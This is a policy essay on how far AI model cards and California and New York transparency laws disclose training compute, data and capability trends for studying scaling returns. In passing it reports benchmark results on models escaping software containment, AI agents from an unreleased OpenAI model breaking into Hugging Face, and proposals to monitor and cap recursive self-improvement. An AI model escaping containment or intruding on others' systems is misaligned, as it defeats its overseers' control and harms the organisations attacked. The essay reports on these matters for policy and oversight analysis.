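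Google publishes many short model cards that refer to one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* states that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and refers readers to the earlier model's card for the architecture, training data and hardware. Naming the parent model helps researchers because it indicates that Gemini 3.7 Flash probably doesn't belong on a scaling curve as a separate pretraining run. But "based on" could mean a little fine-tuning or a great deal of reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash with dates of 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. Gaps of about three weeks suggest modest additional training, although the list gives only each card's latest update, which may be later than the model's release.

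xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and then the model's abilities in three dangerous areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation. Meta's equivalent is its Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report, one of the documents that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines. That essay judges a card by whether an outsider can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. A card could pass this test without a single figure about training.

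### Disclosure before and after the law took effect

OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, had a very similar passage on training. It also said the data came from the public internet, outside partners, and OpenAI's users, trainers and researchers. The Astra card omits these sources. OpenAI may have thought the list redundant, since AB 2013 now requires separate documentation of training data, but someone who reads only the cards learns slightly less than before SB 53.

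In xAI's model cards, the law's influence is visible mainly in the name of the framework they cite. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) already dealt with malicious use and loss of control, and it cited the company's Risk Management Framework. The 2026 card cites a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a name close to the statute's term.

Google expanded its disclosure before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published that November, says it contains more essential information about the Gemini 3 family than earlier cards did, including on the training dataset and intended uses. It lists the hardware as TPUs, Google's own AI chips, but doesn't give a quantity. Google may have been preparing for SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September, but it may also have been responding to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which had started in August. The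 card presents the extra information as a help to developers who build on Gemini.

The best baseline from before the law is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Newsom's experts had relied on. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company's main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company earns the point for training compute if it gives the number of operations to one significant figure, which is precise enough for most arguments about scaling. Other indicators cover training time, hardware and energy use.

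The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, scored Anthropic 46 out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. It found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and with what effects. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can publish most of this information. But IBM doesn't compete for the most capable model, and the companies that do have more to lose by revealing their compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though some of that fall may come from revised indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI.

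SB 53 doesn't require figures on training, so their absence from the cards doesn't show that the law failed. The law may even have prevented a decline in disclosure. If companies were becoming more secretive in 2025, some might have stopped publishing detailed cards without it, and an unchanged level of disclosure would then be a success. Outsiders can't easily check this, because every leading American developer does business in California and there is no comparable group that the law doesn't cover.

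The additions in 2026 also have explanations that don't involve the law. OpenAI introduced several biology tests because it was preparing for the most dangerous tier in its Preparedness Framework, and it replaced several hacking tests because its models had mastered the old ones. Anthropic analyzes its rate of progress because of a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. More capable models need more tests, so the cards would probably have grown longer in 2026 with or without the laws.

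### Safety tests as a record of progress

The tests in the cards that are most useful for the scaling dispute are those that a company runs on two or more models. OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, throughout the Astra card, but raw scores are hard to compare because they can't exceed 100 percent. A rise from 89 to 99 percent is a bigger achievement than a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

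The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by assuming that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds (successes divided by failures) rises in proportion to capability. The table shows the change in odds from Sol to Astra on four hacking tests and one biology test.

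| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | 3.5 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks, average success | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |
| Sandbox Bench: escapes from software containment | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | 17.5 |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | about 59 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | 0.97 |

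Astra is clearly much better than Sol at hacking, but these tests give different estimates of how much better. Some of the spread is noise. Astra failed only two of SRE-Bench's 262 challenges, and one more failure would lower the last hacking figure from 59 to 39. Sandbox Bench has only 22 targets. The rest of the spread may reflect different values of a, or real unevenness in what Astra learned.

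The biology results are more mixed. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 at predicting which engineered virus shells will package successfully. The score for predicting how mutations change one well-studied human protein rose from 0.30 to 0.40. SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, found that Astra set records on two virology tests, scored lower than Sol on another and was better at reproducing published biological AI models. If Astra took far more compute than Sol, a sceptic of scaling could cite the flat results and a supporter could cite the hacking scores, but neither could calculate how much improvement the extra compute brought without knowing how much each model used.

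Anthropic publishes one measure that has no ceiling, so researchers could plot it for years. The company gave expert teams 16 hours to work on biological scenarios with a Claude model, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the estimate is 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, whose card had appeared seven weeks earlier. But the estimates depend on the teams and the graders' judgement. Opus and Mythos are also separate product lines, so the difference between them isn't seven weeks of progress on one model.

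The cards also include results that account for compute used at answering time. OpenAI plots success on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, against the number of tokens each model produced, so readers can compare Astra and Sol after equally long attempts. Astra is ahead, especially when attempts are short. On SRE-Bench, Astra solved more challenges than Sol with about a quarter of the output tokens.

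These plots help separate better training from longer reasoning, but tokens are an unreliable measure of compute. If Astra had four times as many active parameters as Sol, it would use about the same compute to process a quarter as many tokens. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra for OpenAI, estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, but it assumed the same price per token for both models. OpenAI could let readers convert tokens into compute by publishing the number of active parameters, without revealing the size of the training run.

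### Why scores from different cards don't line up

OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models, so the same model name can have different scores in different cards. To track scores over several years, it is safer to use only comparisons within a card and link them, as statisticians do with price indices when the basket of goods changes. If one card compares models A and B on an old test, and the next compares B and C on a new one, B links A to C. This fails if B has changed in the meantime or if the two tests measure different skills.

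Many tests stop being useful before they provide even three data points. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test can't show any improvement in its successor. OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated, because some of these flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed in June to August 2026, but it will need to replace those too once they enter the training data of later models.

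OpenAI also retired two older hacking tests that its models had saturated and a third in favour of newer methods. Among its AI research tests, it dropped one that was becoming saturated and another containing problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. It plans to replace more biology tests. Each replacement makes sense for a safety team checking whether the current model is dangerous. But an old test, even a worse-designed one, would sometimes be more useful for studying returns on compute, because earlier models were tested on it.

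Changes to graders cause similar breaks. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in browser engines. OpenAI found that the public grader misjudged the cause of some flaws, which artificially capped scores, so it added a second check by an AI agent. The new scores should be more accurate, but a rise between the two cards could come from the model or the change in grading.

Scores also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. On a test about failed laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48 percent when refusals counted as wrong answers and 63 percent with an adjustment for refusals, a 15-point difference due only to the scoring rule. Companies sometimes test a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, but refusals still distort the comparison if they test that version of one generation and the public version of the next.

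The results differed even more between two sets of attacks on hardened software. In Irregular's tests, Astra never successfully attacked a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts ran Astra at its highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 assistant agents. It broke into a current browser after 41 hours, the first 29 on a build without some of the usual protections, and gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The two results don't contradict each other, because the targets were different. But a chart with only Irregular's result for Sol and only OpenAI's for Astra would greatly exaggerate the progress between the models. xAI has a similar choice of setup with Grok 4.20, which can work as one agent or as several together.

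Small tests also limit precision. Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, or 78.05 percent, so each bug changes the score by 2.4 percentage points. Future results on this test will be among the more interesting to follow, because OpenAI chose bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Another test to follow is NanoGPT, in which the model has to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set loss. The score is the share of training time saved, and the best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI cautions that success on this small task doesn't demonstrate an ability to design or operate the largest pretraining runs.

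Companies also correct their cards. OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding a mistake in the test setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a statement about training data for the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training set, but it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores came from a separate semi-private set, so the correction doesn't invalidate them. However, only Anthropic's staff could have caught the error, and a researcher who had saved the first version would have had a false account of how the model learned the task.

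Outside testers reduce this dependence on the company, but they have little time and change their methods. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The result was consistent with a model roughly on trend, but METR had too few hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself over 10 business days. METR (2026) also had 10 business days for Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Its constrained version of the NanoGPT task appears in the reviews of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and is the most promising basis for a data series.

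METR did this work unpaid, and from Mythos 5.1 onwards Anthropic could review and edit its summaries before METR approved the final text. METR did not check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or audit the training run. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Scores that stop rising on an old test are therefore weak evidence that scaling has stalled.

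### Anthropic's analysis of its own rate of progress

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, called the AECI, and uses it to check whether its models are improving faster than before. Epoch AI reports that the public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

In April 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight of its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at that pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars.

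The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst puts the break in the trend. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate rests on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single strong model can strongly affect it.

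If Anthropic's research as a whole had accelerated, the Opus line, including Opus 4.7, might also have improved, though perhaps after a delay. A jump in Mythos alone would fit the simpler explanation that Mythos is a bigger model trained with more compute, which would support the case for scaling. Outsiders have only the index, but Anthropic could make this a valuable data point by publishing the compute used for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

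Statements that a model is on trend also need care, because a model can be on a new, faster trend and far above the old one. In the June card, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 on "the expected trendline of improvement", and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the acceleration of AI research as in line with current trends. If the trend rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year at Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the new line would have been about 7 points above the old one when Mythos 5 came out in June, or more than five months of progress at the old rate.

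Release order can also mislead. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had released earlier. A line through every model in order of release would show progress stopping that month. Anthropic avoids this by calculating the slope only from models that advance its frontier.

METR had much deeper access for its separate study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. This is the closest any of these documents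 comes to settling the scaling dispute, but it concerns the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole. Returns on training compute could fall while better methods made up the difference.

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that gives compute a larger role, based on the fact that OpenAI's pace doubled with the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year before Anthropic's did. If AI-assisted research were an additional boost on top of reinforcement learning, one would expect the industry's frontier to have accelerated twice, to four times its original pace. Instead each company seems to have accelerated once. Anthropic may simply have scaled up its reinforcement learning later. dprkay prefers a mixture, with a substantial jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards about 1.63 times the earlier one. The share of compute that Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning in each model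 would help to choose between these accounts, and it is absent from the cards.

The answer now matters for the threshold of doubled progress in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic already has. Anthropic nevertheless decided in the Mythos 5.2 card that the model did not cross the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

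The METR section of that card doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it is older than the study. METR (2026) describes an early snapshot of the model as of 23 September, 47 days before the card came out. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic. At 28.8 points a year, 47 days amount to nearly 4 points on the index, so anyone who plots this result should use the date of the test, not of the card.

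The deeper study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), does not supply the missing evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to combine it.

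## Confidential filings and the states' power to ask for more

METR saw evidence that Anthropic did not let it publish. State officials also receive confidential information from developers. California has collected such filings since SB 53 took effect, and New York will start in January 2027. Officials could learn from the filings about a model that a company uses but never releases. Neither state requires the filings to include compute, loss or the outcome of a training run. New York's regulator could probably require some of these figures by rule, but California would need a new law.

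### What the states receive

Large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York. California protects certain employees who report dangers at their companies.

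| Filing | Who sends it | Required contents | Bearing on the six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large developers, both states | Not specified | Run outcomes and capability scores, if the developer includes them |
| Incident report | Frontier developers or members of the public, both states | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Run outcomes, in rare cases |
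| Employee report | Certain employees, California only | Not specified | Usually none |

The internal-use summaries are the most promising of these because they can cover models that never get a transparency report. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were copies of an unreleased research model (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra internally and assessed the risks, California should have received a summary of that assessment too.

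But the summaries only cover models that a company uses internally. A company that spent 10^27 operations training a model, found it disappointing and never used it would have nothing to assess. Officials would therefore hear about unreleased models that were good enough to use, but not about the failures that a sceptic of scaling most wants to count.

Incident reports will be rarer. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the July break-in did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A report about a model still in training would confirm that the training run existed, but the developer would not have to disclose its size or whether it continued.

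Employees could supply what their companies leave out, but California's special whistleblower protections cover only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows that a large run missed its predicted loss probably doesn't qualify, and a disappointing loss isn't a danger to the public anyway. Late amendments also removed contractors from the protections, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises these changes. They also make false filings harder to catch, because the state has few other ways to detect them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

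### Who may see the filings

California exempts all three kinds of filing from its public records law. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, but they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, according to the statutory text on CounselStack. New York's rule is slightly looser. DIGIT may weigh those risks when it shares a report with another agency, and it must consider sending the report to the attorney general. Within DIGIT, only authorised staff may see the internal-use summaries.

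New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting mistake. In the New York State Senate's text, it covers internal-use assessments reported under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover the summaries, but the argument would probably fail because the act is plainly meant to keep them confidential and the state's freedom of information law separately exempts trade secrets.

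Narayan proposes that states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would let officials in several states compare what a company had told each of them, but it would not give researchers access.

The public will get yearly reports instead. The first from California's Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and DIGIT's first is due a year later. These reports anonymise and aggregate incidents, which protects companies but would make most data on scaling unusable.

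As an invented example, suppose an office learned that three unreleased models were trained with 1, 3 and 9 × 10^26 operations and had capability scores of 150, 158 and 160. The first tripling of compute raised the score by eight points and the second by two, which would suggest sharply diminishing returns if the models were otherwise alike. An aggregated report would give only the averages, 4.3 × 10^26 operations and a score of 156, and readers could not recover the pattern from them.

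DIGIT may include in its yearly report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this does not compromise trade secrets or security. It could therefore publish a finding about returns on compute without the underlying figures, but it would first have to collect those figures and hire someone who could analyse them.

### What an internal-use summary could contain

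Neither state specifies what the quarterly summaries must contain, so a developer could send a useful account of its unreleased models or only general assurances. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes questions that developers could answer in these summaries or in public system cards. The questions cover the capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance of models that do sensitive internal work, such as AI research.

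Some answers would help with the scaling dispute. Developers would say whether an internal model was fine-tuned or distilled from a public one, so readers would know whether to treat the two as separate training runs. They would also give scores on a few public benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the scores every 90 days or after each major internal update, whichever comes sooner. The scores would form a regular series for models the public never sees, though they warn that both benchmarks may soon be too easy for the best models.

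The list also covers inference compute, which is used to run models rather than train them. Developers would report what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models. If that share rose from 20 to 60 percent, officials would learn that the company was relying more on these models for its own work, but not how much compute went into training any of them or how much inference the company performed in total. The list does not include training compute, loss or the outcomes of runs.

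This is reasonable for a proposal about the risks of internal use, but it means that even a developer's complete answers would not fill the main gap in the scaling data.

### New York's power to add requirements

New York's act authorises DIGIT to make rules that implement its provisions. If DIGIT determines that doing so would serve the act's purpose, it also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples are providing information after an incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

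A court would probably read DIGIT's power to "consider" new requirements as a power to impose them, because a regulator doesn't need a statute's permission just to consider something. A developer could still object that the word allows nothing more. It is harder to say whether scaling figures would serve "safety and transparency". They would obviously increase transparency, so the dispute would be about safety, and the arguments differ between the six items.

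DIGIT has the strongest case for requesting compute per run. The act applies only above 10^26 operations, so DIGIT needs to know how developers count operations to know which models it regulates. It could justify asking for each model's total under its ordinary power to implement the act. It could similarly justify asking for parameter counts (N) and training tokens (D), because an official could use them to check the total with the rule C ≈ 6ND. DIGIT could also ask for reinforcement learning compute, since the legal count includes it.

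The act does not use held-out loss to decide which models it covers, so DIGIT would have to argue that loss gives warning of dangerous capabilities. Developers could reply that loss predicts particular dangerous abilities poorly. But OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed basing shared safety standards on loss, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to call it irrelevant to safety. A request for comparable capability scores would be easier to defend, because the act already requires summaries of risk tests and the legislature stressed monitoring the emergence of advanced capabilities in its findings.

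A full list of abandoned and restarted runs would be the hardest request to justify. DIGIT could reasonably ask about runs that a developer stopped because a model behaved dangerously. Runs that ended because of faulty hardware or a disappointing training loss have little to do with catastrophic risk, although they might matter a great deal to someone fitting a scaling curve. The examples in the clause all concern incidents, plans and frameworks, and a court that gave them weight might reject a demand for information about runs that failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

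DIGIT can also ask for more through the disclosure statement that large developers file when they register. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and developers must renew it every two years and update it after any material change. If DIGIT required the compute of a developer's largest training run, a larger run would presumably count as a material change, and the updates would become a running record of each developer's largest runs. The record would leave out smaller runs unless DIGIT asked for those too.

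Another advantage of this route is that the penalty for false information in a disclosure statement applies whatever the subject, whereas the act's general ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. A developer that understated its compute on the form could face the daily $1,000 penalty until it corrected the figure. But that is a small sum for such a company, and DIGIT might never discover the error, because the act gives it no explicit right to inspect training records.

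It's unclear whether outsiders would see the answers. The act's public-records exemption covers incident reports and internal-use assessments, but not disclosure statements. A researcher could request the compute figures, and the company could ask DIGIT to withhold them as trade secrets under the state's general law. DIGIT could avoid this dispute by writing a publication requirement into the rule.

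### Proposals to amend SB 53

California's agencies have no comparable power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the act's definitions. The legislature would therefore have to add a duty to report training figures.

OpenAI asked for amendments in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026), it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections throughout development against models getting around a company's own security. Neither proposal mentions compute, data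 or loss.

The monitoring duty would nevertheless apply at an earlier stage than most of SB 53's present duties. If developers also had to report what they found, the state could learn that a run existed before the company decided whether to release the model. But it would learn this only about runs in which something went wrong, so the reported runs would be a poor sample of training runs in general.

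*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, is broader. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy, since acting too early risks bad rules and waiting risks serious harm. Its summary recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The summary does not mention training inputs, but the report's reasoning would support collecting them, because officials deciding when to act would benefit from knowing whether the next tenfold increase in compute is likely to bring a large jump in capability.

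California's November recommendations come closer to needing compute figures. The Governor wants transparency into automated AI research and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. To apply a cap sensibly, officials would have to estimate how much of a company's progress came from AI doing the research and how much from larger training runs. METR found this difficult even with access to Anthropic's confidential evidence, and the state would have little chance of doing it without compute figures.

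Governor Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but he did not name them. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that Newsom planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could prepare before the bills pass. Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development. A pacing law is the most likely of these to need data on training, because the state would have to measure the pace of development.

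The timing depends largely on the next governor. The new legislature takes office on 7 December. Laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably have to call the session. Becerra has promised standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and a power to shut models down. If the legislature follows that list, a company might have to prove that its model is safe without having to report how much compute it used.

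California is also building a supply of auditors who could eventually check such a figure. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. One lets the state accredit independent verification organisations, and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. The accreditation criteria are due by 1 May 2027 and could include the skills needed to audit a training run.

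### AB 2013 and the size of training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, already requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the number of data points in their datasets, which developers may give in general ranges. This is the closest either state comes to requiring one of the six items, but it doesn't give researchers what they need.

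The main problem is that a data point could be a token, a document or an image. Suppose a company reports more than a billion data points in its summary. The dataset might be smaller than a thousandth of what Chinchilla used if these are tokens, but it has at least a trillion tokens if they are documents of 1,000 tokens each.

In C ≈ 6ND, D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, so even an exact count of the tokens in the dataset would not determine it. A developer that trains three times on a collection of 10 trillion tokens has a D of 30 trillion, while one that trains once on a tenth of it has a D of 1 trillion. For models of the same size, the two runs differ thirtyfold in compute, although their public summaries could be identical. A rule meant to collect scaling data would need to require developers to report tokens processed, by model and by stage of training.

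xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025, arguing that the law forced it to give up trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that compliance would reveal any trade secret. His ruling was not a final decision on whether the law is constitutional. It is also limited comfort for anyone who wants compute figures. A developer can satisfy AB 2013 with general descriptions, whereas a rule that demanded the exact compute of each run would let the company point to a specific number that it had kept secret and that rivals would like to know.

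### Objections and possible compromises

Developers have reason to keep some of this information from rivals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even naming the family an internal model belongs to could reveal a new pretraining run well before release. News that a company had shifted much of its compute to internal research could also push competitors to do the same. The states would have to weigh these risks against the value of the data, but they could reduce the risks by asking for less precise data, delaying disclosure or limiting who sees it.

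If the state published compute only in ranges, readers could make only rough estimates of the gain from scaling. Suppose the ranges were 1 to 3, 3 to 10 and 10 to 30 × 10^26 operations, and a company's capability score rose by 10 points between a model in the lowest range and one in the highest. The second model used between 3.3 and 30 times as much compute, so the company gained between 7 and 19 points per tenfold increase. That estimate would rule out a gain of 2 points or 50, but it is too wide to show a slowdown from 15 points to 10. Rounding compute to one significant figure would be much more useful. If the two runs rounded to 1 × 10^26 and 1 × 10^27, the same gain would be between 8 and 12.5 points per tenfold increase.

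Another option is to publish ratios. Magic's loss figures show that ten times the compute cut loss by 9 percent, and that result would be just as informative about returns on compute if Magic had not disclosed the absolute amounts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish normalised figures, and they note that Anthropic already tracks its "raw compute scaleup". Ratios give weak protection, however, because a rival that learned the compute of one model in the series could calculate all the others.

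Delaying publication protects secrets about current plans but makes the data less relevant. With a one-year delay, readers in December 2026 would have compute figures only for runs up to December 2025. Those figures would not cover the steep fall in OpenAI's loss since February, the part of the record people are now arguing about. With a six-month delay, they would cover the start of that fall.

Charnock and colleagues would send the most sensitive details only to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements. This best answers the objection that disclosure would help rivals, provided the state can keep the information secure. But it would do little to inform public debate unless officials published their conclusions, and the public would then have to trust an analysis it could not repeat. Still, an independent office's finding that returns to scaling had fallen would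 be more credible than a company's denial.

The compelled-speech objection is that a state may not force a company to publish statements against its will. American courts are generally more lenient when a business must disclose plain facts than when it must express an opinion, though they disagree about how far that leniency extends beyond advertising. The states already require companies to summarise their judgement of whether their models are dangerous, and a count of operations is closer to a plain fact than that judgement is. The state would need to define the count carefully, because developers can now justify totals that differ threefold for the same project. A confidential filing would also be easier to defend against the objection than a compulsory publication.

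Federal law could override these state requirements. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use and deployment. A document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the draft would override, according to ArcaMax. The draft would probably also have blocked any state requirement to report the compute of every training run. A state might still have been able to require reporting when a model was released, but that would have excluded training runs that never led to a release.

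The threat from Congress has since receded. July's FRONTIER Act limited the override to three specific functions, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. By early December, none of the three main federal proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The executive branch remains a risk because a Justice Department task force, according to Moses, targets AI laws, including California's.

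## Testing a scaling claim with the filings

Suppose a sceptic claims that a developer's successive models gain less and less from each tenfold increase in training compute. For two models, the gain per tenfold increase is

G = (S₂ − S₁) / log₁₀(C₂/C₁)

where S is a capability score and C is training compute. If the second model scores 10 points more with ten times the compute, G is 10. If it needed a hundred times the compute, G is 5.

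Testing the claim that G falls over time requires at least two values of G, and therefore at least three models. The state filings supply release dates, some test scores and, at best, confirmation that a model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The remaining data has to come from outside researchers, the press or companies' voluntary statements.

### The capability score

System cards contain many scores, but companies change their tests too often for the scores to form a continuous series from one card to the next. The best public substitute is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its results are between 10 and 90 percent, since results near the extremes barely distinguish between models.

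The index, which is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses only benchmark results, not time or compute. If it were built on the assumption that bigger runs produce better models, the test would be partly circular.

The choice of scale still affects the result. A 10-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI by about 8, wherever on the scale it occurs. But G could be constant on the index and still fall or rise when measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish. The sceptic should therefore name the measure before looking at the numbers.

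Many models also come in several versions. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.2 scores 153.3 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, a gain of 5.4 points. The Pro versions, which use more compute on each answer, score 155.1 and 161.7. Mixing the versions by mistake would give a gain of 8.4 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 Pro, or 3.6 points from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5. Even a comparison of matching versions is uncertain, because Epoch's 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156.4 to 161.5. Epoch also changed its statistical method in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, so a researcher should take all the scores from the same edition.

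Anthropic's in-house version of the index can't fill gaps in the public one. It relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and according to a summary page titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Neither state requires developers to disclose C in a filing, so outsiders usually turn to Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating C when a developer hasn't published it.

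Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and data, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. It counts only active parameters and multiplies by the number of passes if the developer trained on the same data several times.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves. It is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, a 2020 model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and an assumed utilization of 30 percent, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 operations. At 50 percent, it would be 1.35 × 10^22. Developers rarely publish utilization, and in one analysis Epoch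 AI had estimates of it for only 22 models.

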